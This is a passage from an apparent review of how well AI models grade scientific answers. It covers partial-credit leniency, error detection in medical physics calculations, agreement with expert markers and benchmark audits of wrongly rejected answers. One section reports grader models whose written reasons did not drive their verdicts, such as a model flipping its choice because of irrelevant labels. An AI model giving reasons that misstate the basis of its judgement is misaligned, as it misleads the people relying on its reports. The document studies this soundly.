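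Mao and colleagues used a model to suggest a cause for each of the 64 large disagreements between Gemini 3 Pro and the experts, then had experts correct the suggestions. In 26 cases the disagreement was about how many marks to deduct for an error, often because Gemini gave partial credit for work that came after it. In 20, Gemini was more lenient than the experts about a gap in the logic, such as a missing condition. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting. These counts don't separate marks that were too high from marks that were too low, but Gemini gave too much credit in all four cases described in detail.

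One of the four is a trigonometry problem worth 14 points. Students had to simplify a function *f*(*x*), find *f*(0), the period and the intervals where the function increases, and prove an inequality for *x* between −π/4 and π/4. One student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x*, which is twice the correct value, sin 2*x*. The expert awarded the answer 2 points. Gemini identified the mistake and called it a "Major Error", but awarded 11 points.

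Gemini gave full credit for *f*(0) and the period, which is defensible because doubling the sine term changes neither. It also gave partial credit for the later steps because they followed logically from the wrong function. This is harder to defend for the inequality. Gemini noticed that the wrong function has the same minimum on the interval as the right one, −1/2, and called this a coincidence. The coincidence let the student reach the required conclusion, but the student's proof doesn't establish the inequality for the right function.

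Gemini found the error and called it serious, but deducted 3 points where the expert deducted 12. In another case, a student checked only the first three terms of a sequence before concluding that it was geometric, and then left a term out of a sum. The student's formula gives 0 for a sum of one term, when the correct answer is 2. Gemini named both faults but took off only one point for the missing proof, and gave 10 points out of 14 where the expert gave 5.

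Some of this is a disagreement about marking policy, since some marking schemes, like the one GPT-6 Astra used for the physics exam, credit work that follows from an earlier error. But the rubric here was cumulative, so "3 points" beside a line meant everything up to that line was correct. The prompt's instruction to award partial credit "based on how far the student progressed correctly" also suggests stopping at the first serious error. But the prompt also included instructions to focus on understanding and overlook weak presentation, which may explain some of the leniency about skipped steps.

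Gemini's main problem was probably not that it missed errors. When Mao and colleagues told it to verify each step before scoring, the share of answers it misjudged by 2 points or more rose from 28.7 to 34.8 percent. Showing it two marked answers to the same problem, one good and one poor, lowered the share only to 26.0 percent. Gemini also applied the whole rubric in one call, and models tend to be more lenient when they judge many rules at once.

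### Mistakes that models find familiar

All four graders did better on model-written answers than on real students' answers. The model-written answers came from mostly small, older models told to answer as high-school students. Gemini 3 Pro made a large error on about one in eight of these answers, but on more than a quarter of the students' answers. Testing only on model-written answers would also favour Gemini over Qwen 3.5 Plus, although Qwen did slightly better on the students' answers.

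Mao and colleagues suggest that students' mistakes are less predictable than models' mistakes. They gave a small language model the start of each faulty passage and recorded the highest probability it assigned to any word or symbol in the next step. This averaged 0.11 for students and 0.33 for models. The result fits the idea that graders handle familiar mistakes better, but it doesn't prove that unfamiliarity causes the poor grading.

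Untidy writing does not seem to be the main cause. A model rewrote 72 student answers that Gemini had marked inaccurately, putting them in a textbook style without correcting them, and Gemini's marks were still off by 2 points or more on 64 of them. The improvement on the other eight could be partly chance, since the answers were selected because Gemini had marked them inaccurately the first time.

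A test on synthetic answers can therefore make a grader look much safer than it will be in a classroom. The same concern applies to the Durham results on structured physics questions, which also came from model-written answers. Model-written answers are the right test for a benchmark that grades only models, but they should come from current models, whose mistakes may differ from those of the small models used here. The size of the gap in physics is also uncertain, because the comparison used only 14 problems, all in mathematics.

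### Does seeing the working help?

A grader has to find an error before it can take off marks for it. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested this step alone by asking 12 models to check medical physics calculations, such as how much radiation a machine must deliver for a prescribed dose. Half of the calculations were correct and half had one planted error. The models saw each calculation once with a colleague's full working and once with only the final result. They had all the input data both times, and returned a verdict of correct or incorrect instead of a mark. A deterministic verifier scored the verdicts. The table shows seven of the models.

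| Model | Wrong rejected, working shown | Wrong rejected, result only | Correct rejected, working shown | Correct rejected, result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 99% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 95% | 3% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83% | 97% | 5% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 96% | 5% | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96% | 90% | 67% | 85% |
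| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 95% | 61% | 71% |

The working made little difference for the best five models, which include the first two in the table. With or without it, they rejected at least 96.7 percent of the wrong calculations and at most 4 percent of the correct ones. But most of the errors were large, with 85 percent changing the final result by at least 5 percent. A checker that did no calculation and only rejected results outside the usual range would have caught 37 percent of the errors.

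The working made the two gpt-oss models more lenient, much as plausible explanations did with the graders in JUPE. By the signal detection formulas used in JUPE, the decision criterion fell from 0.73 to −0.35 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.57 to −0.36 for gpt-oss-120b. But neither model became worse at telling right from wrong, as discriminability rose from 2.0 to 2.5 for gpt-oss-20b and stayed at about 2.5 or 2.6 for gpt-oss-120b.

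Without the working, gpt-oss-20b rejected more of the 150 wrong calculations (144 instead of 123) but gave the right corrected value for fewer of them (88 instead of 103). A model that sees only the result has to redo the calculation, and if it makes a mistake of its own, it may reject the colleague's result whether that result is right or wrong. gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong correction for all 37 of the correct results it rejected. The working therefore helped these models find the actual error, although it also led them to accept more wrong calculations.

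Working can still mislead when the error is something missing. In one kind of radiotherapy, the tumour is 100 centimetres from the radiation source, but physicists calibrate the machine at a point slightly further away, at 101.5 centimetres for one type of beam. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so the tumour receives more than the calibration point by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{101.5}{100}\right)^2 \approx 1.03$$

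In one example, a calculation that leaves this factor out of the formula sets the machine to 317 units instead of 307.7, an overdose of 3 percent. Every number follows correctly from the incomplete formula, so the working is coherent but physically wrong, like the argon student's answer.

Nusrat tested six models on 20 calculations with this error. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 20 when they saw the working. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 17, GPT-6 Luna 16 and gpt-oss-120b 18. Sonnet had left the factor out of all 20 of its own calculations, which probably explains why it accepted the error so often. GPT-6 Luna's result is more surprising, because it had included the factor in 17 of its own 20. Some graders in JUPE likewise accepted wrong answers to easy questions that they could answer correctly.

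Claude Opus 5.5 had trouble only when it couldn't see the colleague's working. It included the factor in all 20 of its own calculations, but when it saw only the colleague's result, it accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results. It also rejected 6 correct results, and for 5 of these it proposed a value that ignored the factor. Seeing the working seems to have prompted it to check for a step that it sometimes forgot when it saw only a number.

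Nusrat chose this error after seeing models miss it in the main test, so these rates don't measure how often graders generally overlook a missing factor. No physicists did the same checks for comparison.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A grader can also reject a wrong answer without identifying the error. In the main test, Mistral Large 3 rejected 144 of the 150 faulty worksheets but correctly identified the first wrong step in only 97. Gemma 3 27B rejected 104 and identified the first wrong step in 44. When marking with a rubric, such a grader might take points off correct steps and give full credit to the wrong one.

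In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons behind correct verdicts on simulation code. They took 32 short programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids, and made a copy of each that still ran but got the physics wrong, for example because of a reversed sign. They also varied the comments and variable names, which gave 256 programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash read each program and judged whether it was physically valid. The models could then run and test it, and revise their verdict.

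When a model correctly called a program invalid, a separate grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared its justification with the actual defects. The grader also had the valid version of the program. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning missed every real defect in 31 percent of its justifications and made a false claim about the code in 21 percent. Gemini 3.7 Flash named at least one real defect every time and made false claims in 3 to 5 percent.

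Running a program can show that something is wrong without showing what. In one broken program, a reversed sign made the numbers blow up. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off, ran the program and attributed the failure to the formula for the speed of a shock wave, which was correct. Gemini 3.7 Flash found the reversed sign by reading the code.

Because a model grader produced these figures, Berman and colleagues had a human expert judge 20 of the justifications without seeing the grader's labels. The expert and the grader agreed in 18 of the 20 cases on whether the justification named none, some or all of the defects, and in 18 on whether it made a false claim. Of the 10 justifications by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the expert found that 3 named no real defect and 4 made a false claim, while the grader had counted 4 and 6. None of the 10 by Gemini 3.7 Flash had either problem. The grader may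 therefore have been slightly too harsh on the older model, but the expert confirmed that some correct verdicts rested on bad reasons, though the sample is too small to show how many.

Newer models can still run the wrong test. In a wave simulation, Gemini 3.7 Flash overlooked a spurious force that broke a conservation law. It declared the program valid after checking that the output matched the values it expected, a test that looked rigorous but did not target the defect.

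The study also shows that graders can judge the seriousness of errors too strictly as well as too leniently. The valid programs were simplified textbook examples, and models sometimes criticised shortcuts that did not spoil the physics. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning accepted only 25 percent of the valid programs that had misleading comments, even when it could run them. A grader that is merely too strict would still score a valid program above its broken counterpart, so Berman and colleagues also asked for scores from 0 to 10 and compared each pair. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the broken program the higher score in 15 percent of pairs after reading the code and in 6 percent after running it.

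### Do the stated reasons drive the score?

A grader's comments are useful for checking its marks only if it based the marks on the reasons it gives. In the Humanity's Last Exam tests, a false answer key led models to report errors in the middle of sound solutions, which suggests that some models decided the answer was wrong and then looked for a reason.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied this in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, using document summaries instead of science answers. Most of their tests used two paraphrased summaries of nearly equal quality. Two people compared 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. Five small open models judged which summary was better and explained why. They then repeated the task with labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software, with the same labels swapped, or with uninformative badges. None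 of these changes should have affected a verdict based on the quality of the texts.

Without labels, Mistral-7B chose summary 1 in 550 of 1,000 pairs. With any of the three kinds of label, it chose summary 1 all 1,000 times. Swapping the labels didn't reverse the preference, so Mistral may have reacted to the presence of labels more than to their content. The quality of the summaries could not account for the change, whatever reasons Mistral's explanations gave.

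The explanations also changed when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report an average difference of about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible. By their formula, two explanations of the same verdict would need nearly opposite meanings to differ that much. That is hard to believe, so the figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. The changed verdicts are more convincing than the changed explanations, which are weak evidence because almost any change to a prompt can alter how a model phrases its answer.

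Two further tests changed the style of one summary, by padding it with redundant text or making its tone more confident. When the graders were simply asked for a verdict, each change moved 4 to 11 percent of the verdicts towards the altered summary. Telling the graders to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency raised the shift to 8 to 14 percent. It was at most 2 percent when they had to write notes with supporting quotations for each criterion, then score the summaries from those notes alone.

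A grader that must settle on its evidence before scoring has less room to invent reasons afterwards. But with this method and no labels, the graders called 82 to 94 percent of pairs ties. That is right for near-identical summaries, but it is weak evidence of how well they would separate a good answer from a bad one. The five models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the results have no confidence intervals.

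The method may also help less in physics. A grader can check a summary's accuracy against the document, but a quotation from a student's answer shows only what the student wrote. A grader could accurately quote the argon student's claim that higher total pressure shifts the equilibrium and give the answer full marks because it fails to detect that the claim is false. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote its analysis of the trigonometry answer before the score, and it gave the answer 11 out of 14 despite clearly identifying the error.

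## How closely do model graders agree with specialists?

In the most favourable studies, a model grader agrees with specialists about as well as the specialists agree with one another. But agreement is usually closer on average marks across many answers than on the mark for a single answer, and in several studies it is weakest when the grader has to decide whether an argument holds.

### As close as two experts

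The best result for a strong current grader comes from AI research, not physics. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a database that helps language models propose research ideas. Three experts scored 72 of these ideas on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness, without knowing which system had produced each one. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with an average of 0.57 between experts. Weaker graders agreed less with the experts, with correlations as low as 0.43 for the small open model Qwen3.8-27B.

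Soundness was the only one of the six qualities on which Astra agreed with the experts less well than they agreed with one another. The experts also agreed with one another least on soundness. To score it, a grader had to judge whether the assumptions were clear, the method suited the problem and the expected results followed from the proposed mechanism. Of the six qualities, it is the closest to physical support.

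Soundness marks also depended on how much detail an idea included. Liu and colleagues expanded short descriptions of ideas into full research plans with the same core claim and mechanism. For one set of ideas, the average soundness mark from Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while the marks for importance fell slightly. Some of the rise may be fair, because stating its assumptions makes a plan's argument better. But the test included no deliberately unsound ideas, so it doesn't show whether extra detail would also raise the mark of a bad mechanism.

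### The same Olympiad team

In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 mark the handwritten work of 416 people. 350 had sat a national exam of the Indian Physics Olympiad, 26 had attended the camp that selects India's team for the international contest, and 40 had taken a university exam in quantum mechanics. GPT-5.5 received the questions, solutions and official rubrics, but not the examiners' marks. It graded everything twice, the second time with revised instructions.

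Its total scores correlated strongly with the official ones, at 0.91 to 0.97 in the first round and 0.93 to 0.96 in the second. At the selection camp, its top five matched the examiners' top five in both rounds, though in a different order. This agreement is less impressive if the gap between fifth and sixth place was wide, because even a rough grader would then pick the same team. On the national exam, GPT-5.5's top ten included only 3 of the examiners' top ten in the first round and 7 in the second.

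Agreement on individual parts of questions was lower. GPT-5.5 matched the official mark exactly on 63 percent of 7,058 parts in the first round and 70 percent in the second. Where the examiner had given partial credit, GPT-5.5 gave the same amount only a third of the time, even in the second round.

GPT-5.5 tended to mark too generously. In the first round, its marks for written conceptual reasoning were too high by an average of 13.3 percent of the available marks, compared with 4.7 percent for numerical questions. In the second round, these averages fell to 4.3 and 0.7 percent. In that round, it gave some credit, typically about one mark, to 20 percent of the parts that the examiners had marked zero. It also took marks off 13 percent of the parts that had earned full credit.

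One answer from the quantum mechanics exam shows how a plausible response can earn too many marks. Students had to draw and explain a rotation that represents Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method. One student drew something like a circuit and described the algorithm in general terms. GPT-5.5 gave the answer 2 marks out of 3, while the official mark was 0.5. In the second round, with a more explicit rubric, GPT-5.5 also gave 0.5. But Pathak and colleagues had revised their instructions after studying disagreements on these same exam papers, so the second-round results may be better than GPT-5.5 would do on a new exam.

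### Checks that a grader can calculate

Agreement can be very high when a grader can run code to test a claim. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to find formulas that describe scientific data. GPT-5.4-mini then checked whether each formula behaved like a plausible law, for example by staying positive or rising where it should. One model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear physics problem contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist, and it failed the checks.

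Five experts repeated 892 of these checks without seeing the grader's verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the expert majority on 92 percent of those checks, with a kappa of 0.82. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.87. This comparison slightly favours the grader, because it was compared with the majority view, which is steadier than any one expert's.

The experts also rated how much of a hidden formula each model had recovered, on a five-level scale. GPT-5.4-mini matched the experts' rating exactly only 66.7 percent of the time, but it was within one level 98.5 percent of the time. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.84 between GPT-5.4-mini and the experts, the same as between the experts themselves.

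These results are encouraging for explanations that a grader can turn into a calculation. A grader can test whether a formula gives a negative mass just by putting in some numbers. It can't test the argon student's explanation that way, although it could still calculate the reaction quotient itself.

### Criteria that settle the research question

Agreement was lower on long physics investigations. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 research tasks, mostly about how matter responds to intense or extremely short laser pulses. The agents had to run their own calculations and write a report. GPT-5.6 Sol graded each report on 20 yes-or-no criteria worth half a point each, and separately judged how fully the report settled the research question.

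GPT-5.6 Sol could catch a confident claim that contradicted the evidence. In one task, agents had to explain how the direction of an electron leaving an atom changes with laser intensity. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that the angle always fell as the intensity rose, but in its own data some curves rose and others rose and then fell. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the report 4.5 out of 10 and judged that its main conclusion had no support.

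To check the grading more widely, five experts with physics training reviewed two reports for each task and two criteria for each report. They agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 81.8 percent of the 192 usable judgements, out of 200 in total. On criteria tied to whether the research question was settled, they agreed on 60 of 79, or 75.9 percent. With so few judgements, the true rate for criteria like these could plausibly be between 65 and 84 percent.

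Mao, Dai and colleagues favoured criteria that had important scientific consequences and that an expert could assess from limited evidence, rather than choosing at random. Favouring consequential criteria may have lowered agreement, if those are harder to grade, while favouring easily assessed ones may have raised it. We therefore can't tell from the figures how often the grader was right across all 20 criteria.

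Mao, Dai and colleagues also don't report in which direction the grader erred, only how often the experts agreed with it. The benchmark makes the agents look better than they are if most of the 19 disagreements on the key criteria were false acceptances, and worse if most were false rejections. The paper gives no figure for agreement between the experts either, so some of the disagreements may reflect criteria on which two physicists would also differ. Still, it reports more than FrontierScience, which claims agreement without giving numbers.

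### Biology and two health professions

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, compared model and human graders on specialised biology in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026). Three biologists with doctorates first marked 48 written answers about laboratory techniques. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology then marked the same answers, using the same rubrics as the models. GPT-4.1, an old model by current standards, came at least as close to the biologists' marks as the research assistants did, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

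That result is useful for anyone choosing between a model and an untrained marker, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 could replace a biologist. The pilot had only three non-experts, and Dev and colleagues advise developers to check a grader against specialists before using it. They also found that a single rubric reduced the average error, as a share of the marking scale, by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker baselines, including GPT-4.1 nano and small models trained for grading. Because the comparison was with those baselines, the reduction doesn't measure closeness to expert agreement.

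In an earlier and more direct comparison, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two replies to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64 percent of the time and with the psychologists 60 percent. The dietitians agreed with one another 75 percent of the time and the psychologists 72 percent. Choosing at random would give about 50 percent agreement, so in each field GPT-4 got only about halfway from chance to the specialists' agreement with one another.

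Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with specialists by 4 percentage points in both fields. With 25 questions, that is about one extra agreement in each field, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

The written reasons are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called a reply harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. Szymanski and colleagues found that GPT-4 often overlooked harmful or inaccurate advice of this kind. It also tended to treat more detailed replies as clearer, while the specialists preferred simple language. GPT-4 is now very old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current graders, but the soundness marks in InsightPro suggest that some preference for detail remains.

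### Why averages look better than single marks

A grader can be unreliable on single answers and still rank students or models well. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) measured agreement on both single answers and rankings in chemical kinetics, the study of reaction rates. Ten models had to identify which of 20 mechanisms produced simulated data, choosing up to five experiments along the way. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the models' written reasoning from 0 to 2 on each of several steps, and the researchers averaged the two graders' scores.

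Two people with chemistry expertise scored 60 passages of this reasoning, six from each model. They looked at two steps: predicting how the rival mechanisms would behave, and designing an experiment to tell them apart. The table gives the Spearman correlations for single passages and for each model's average.

| Step and comparison | 60 single passages | Averages for 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, chemist with chemist | 0.65 | 0.94 |
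| Prediction, graders with each chemist | 0.59 and 0.72 | 0.86 and 0.92 |
| Experiment design, chemist with chemist | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Experiment design, graders with each chemist | 0.41 and 0.54 | 0.58 and 0.82 |

Averaging helps because some errors are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the typical error of an average over *n* answers is

$$\text{error of the average} = \frac{\text{error of one mark}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

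With six passages, an error of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.2. Real differences in quality between the models don't shrink this way, so they become easier to see. The chemists' agreement on experiment design is the only figure in the table that fell, but the drop may be chance, because with only ten models its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 0.91.

The same effect helps explain the Olympiad results. Each score on the national exam combined marks for 12 question parts, while each score at the selection camp combined 73. GPT-5.5's errors therefore had many more chances to cancel at the camp, where it picked the right team, than on the national exam, where it missed several of the top ten.

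Averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction. A grader that gives an extra half mark for confident, well-organised prose will favour the model that writes that way, and grading a thousand more answers will make the unfair ranking more stable.

Kuroki and colleagues warn that a plausible account can score highly on their own benchmark even if the proposed experiment is a poor one, because the graders are given the reasoning but not how informative the experiment turned out to be. When they told nine of the models to work through the reasoning steps explicitly, the average prediction score rose for all nine. The models' accuracy at identifying the mechanism changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. The higher scores may still reflect predictions that really became more specific.

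The next table lists the main agreement results. They use different measures, so a correlation in one row can't be ranked against a percentage in another.

| Study | Field | Task | Grader | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | AI research | Score 72 ideas on six qualities | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | Correlation 0.59 (0.57 between experts) |
| Pathak and colleagues | Physics | Mark exams by 416 people | GPT-5.5, second round | Official examiners | Correlation of totals 0.93–0.96; 70% of parts exact |
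| Huang and colleagues | Six scientific disciplines | Make 892 checks on formulas | GPT-5.4-mini, running code | 5 | 92% agreement, kappa 0.82 (0.87 between experts) |
| Mao, Dai and colleagues | Physics | Judge 192 selected criteria | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 81.8% agreement; 75.9% on key criteria |
| Kuroki and colleagues | Chemical kinetics | Score 60 passages on two steps | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | Correlation 0.41–0.72 on single passages |
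| Dev and colleagues | Biology | Mark 48 written answers | GPT-4.1 | 3 | At least as accurate as three non-experts |
| Szymanski and colleagues | Dietetics and mental health | Choose between two replies | GPT-4 | 20 | 64% and 60% agreement (75% and 72% between experts) |

### Noise in the human marks

Specialists make errors too, which limits how closely any grader can match them. The Durham physics essays were an extreme case, because the human markers barely agreed with one another.

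The limit is less severe in InsightPro but still matters. The correlation between experts is 0.57, so if their errors are independent, even a perfect judge of quality would have a correlation of only about 0.75 (the square root of 0.57) with any one of them. Astra's 0.59 is close to what another expert would achieve but well below what a perfect judge would.

The 0.59 would be less impressive if it came from comparing Astra with the average of the three experts' marks, because an average contains less noise and is easier to agree with. A fourth expert as good as the other three would have a correlation of about 0.67 with that average, so Astra would agree with it less closely than another expert would.

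Human graders often disagree most about middling answers. Pathak and colleagues cite a study by Tang, Ambrose and Cheng in which four instructors marked 20 physics answers. With a general rubric, their agreement was 0.88 overall but only 0.28 on the middling answers, on a measure where 1 is complete agreement. Part of that drop is expected, because middling answers are closer in quality and small errors can easily change their order. But a checklist raised agreement on those answers to 0.89, so much of the disagreement seems to have come from the rubric.

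The official Olympiad marks are probably less noisy than one person's marks, because a second examiner checked them before release and students could ask for a review. But nobody independently re-marked the papers for the study, so we don't know whether another examiner would have matched more than 70 percent of the marks for question parts.

### When high agreement means little

Exact agreement can rank a worse grader above a better one, even when the human marks are perfect. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a grader that accepts them all has 90 percent agreement. A grader that catches all 10 wrong answers but rejects 15 of the right ones has 85 percent agreement, yet it is much more useful for finding unsupported explanations.

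The same rate of agreement can give a different kappa depending on the makeup of the sample. Huang and colleagues chose a sample spread across high and low scores, and their 92 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.82. If the grader and the experts had each passed 90 percent of the checks, the same agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.56.

The 81.8 percent agreement on the laser physics tasks is harder to interpret because it comes without a kappa or a breakdown of passes and failures. Kappa would be about 0.64 if the grader and the experts each passed half of the criteria, but about 0.43 if they each passed four-fifths.

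### Correcting a pass rate

If researchers know how often a grader accepts right and wrong answers, they can estimate how many answers are really correct. Let *t* be the true share of correct answers, *a* the share of correct answers that the grader accepts (its true acceptance rate) and *f* its false acceptance rate. The observed pass rate, *p*, combines the two kinds of acceptance:

$$p = t\,a + (1-t)\,f$$

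Solving this for *t* gives the correction:

$$t = \frac{p - f}{a - f}$$

Suppose a grader accepts 60 percent of a model's answers, and in tests it accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. The true share correct is then (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50 percent. Out of 100 answers, the grader would accept 45 of the 50 correct ones and 15 of the 50 wrong ones, for a total of 60.

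The correction works well only if the grader accepts correct answers much more often than wrong ones. In JUPE, the test of plausible explanations by Cai and colleagues, the average grader accepted 87.4 percent of correct answers and 70.3 percent of wrong ones with plain justifications, for an overall pass rate of about 78 percent. The formula recovers the true figure of 47 percent from this rate. But if the estimate of false acceptance were 5 points lower, the formula would give 59 percent, and if it were 5 points higher, 25 percent. An error of 5 points would not be unusual for a single grader tested on 96 wrong answers, as in JUPE.

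The two acceptance rates also have to be measured on answers like the ones being graded. When GPT-4o saw the models' reasoning in the trivia test by Tu and colleagues, it accepted 29 percent of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers but 87 percent of DeepSeek-V3.1's. Correcting DeepSeek's score with Qwen's rate would leave most of the over-credit in place, so comparing two models fairly requires separate rates for each. The correction also applies only to the total score and can't identify which accepted answers are wrong.

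## How often do graders refuse credit to correct physics?

Graders also reject correct physics answers, and how often they do so depends heavily on the kind of grader. Programs that compare formulas can reject half or more of the correct answers. Model graders seem to reject far fewer, at least when the reference answer is right. In several physics benchmarks, the reference answer is often wrong.

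### An audit of rejected answers

The most detailed evidence comes from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a September 2026 audit led by researchers at Yale University. It covers six benchmarks of questions with definite final answers. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote new questions for HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level physics).

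Physics PhD students reviewed the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on four of the benchmarks. A question counted as failed only if the grader had rejected every attempt, with up to five attempts on PHYBench and HLE-Physics and one on the other two. The reviewers chose among three causes of failure. A *model error* is a wrong answer to a sound question. A *grader error* is a rejected answer that was correct and equivalent to the reference answer. A *benchmark error* is a faulty reference answer or a faulty question, such as one that omits a necessary assumption. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had passed them, but they had no record of the original verdicts, so they could not count grader errors.

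| Benchmark | Original grader | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Program | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Program | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Program, backed up by a model | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | Model | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | Model | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | Outside service that gives only total scores | 21 | Unknown | 5 |

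On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the reviewers traced 148 of 152 failures to the grader or the benchmark and the other four to the model.

The reviewers also saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them. Two people labelled 196 of the 250 cases on the first four benchmarks, and a third settled the 56 on which they disagreed. Most of these disagreements were over whether the grader or the benchmark was at fault. One of the two reviewers blamed the model in only 22 of them. Even if the model was at fault in all 22, it would account for at most 34 of the 250 failures.

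### Two ways to write one tension

One PHYBench question describes three identical balls that touch one another on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top, and each ball weighs *P*. The question asks for the tension in the rope, *T*.

The four centres form a regular tetrahedron. The top ball therefore presses on each lower ball with a force of *P*/√6, of which *P*/(3√2) pushes outwards. The rope pulls each lower ball inwards with a force of √3 *T*. Setting the two equal gives *T* = *P*/(3√6), which was GPT-5.6 Sol's answer. The reference answer was (√6/18)*P*. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows that they are the same:

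$$\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}} = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,P}{3 \times 6} = \frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}\,P$$

Both expressions come to about 0.136*P*, but PHYBench's program gave the answer a score of zero. The program bases its score on how much editing would turn one expression into the other.

The audit counts give a rough false rejection rate for each grader, assuming that the answers it accepted were correct. PRISM-Physics's program accepted 26 answers and wrongly rejected 48, so it rejected about 65 percent of the correct answers. PHYBench's program rejected 40 of 84 correct answers, or 48 percent, even though each question allowed up to five attempts. The rate was about 4 percent on both UGPhysics (3 of 81) and HLE-Physics (4 of 108), where a model did some or all of the grading. The rates for PHYBench and HLE-Physics are probably too low, because a false rejection is not counted if a later attempt passes.

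Model graders can also reject an answer because of its form. On an HLE-Physics question about the force between the ends of a slightly stretched polymer, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct force with a minus sign to show attraction, along with a more general formula for larger extensions. The reference answer gave only the size of the force, and the grader rejected the model's answer.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a similar pattern for rule-based programs, which on average accept 86 to 93 percent of correct answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58 percent on general science questions. At least 99 percent of the mathematics answers they accept are right. Model graders tend to accept more wrong answers, but they don't always reject fewer correct ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a program produced 10.4 percent false rejections and no false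 acceptances, while a model grader produced 16.2 percent false rejections and 33.6 percent false acceptances.

The flexibility that helps a model grader recognise a correct answer can also make it too generous. In a mathematics example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a program rejected a correct list of number pairs because the answer put each pair in its own box. OpenAI's o3 accepted the list, but elsewhere it gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly correct. The same flexibility helped GPT-5.5 grade the physics Olympiad papers that Pathak and colleagues studied. One student made a factor-of-two error when copying a result into the answer box, and GPT-5.5 gave credit for the correct working on the earlier pages.

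### Faulty answers and faulty questions

Benchmark errors account for 143 of the 250 reviewed failures, more than grader errors and model errors combined. The audit does not count faulty reference answers separately from faulty questions, but its examples include both.

One HLE-Physics question is about the angles between four stars as two observers in different frames of reference see them. It asks for the value of

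$$\frac{1 - \cos\theta_{14}}{1 - \cos\theta_{34}}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The reference answer was −√2 because its author had the right expression but made an arithmetic mistake at the end. This fraction can't be negative, since a cosine is never greater than 1. Anyone could have rejected the reference answer by checking its sign, without solving the problem.

The reference answer to one UGPhysics question has a subtler fault. The question is whether a particle on a spring can ever return to its equilibrium position sooner with less than critical damping than with critical damping, and the reference answer is no. Critical damping does give the fastest return without overshooting, but the question doesn't rule out overshooting. Released from rest, a lightly damped particle swings through the equilibrium position, while a critically damped one only creeps towards it.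 The reference answer makes the same mistake as the argon student, applying a real rule outside its conditions.

Other questions have no single answer. One CritPt problem requires the energy of a magnetic model but doesn't specify which of two common spin conventions to use. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

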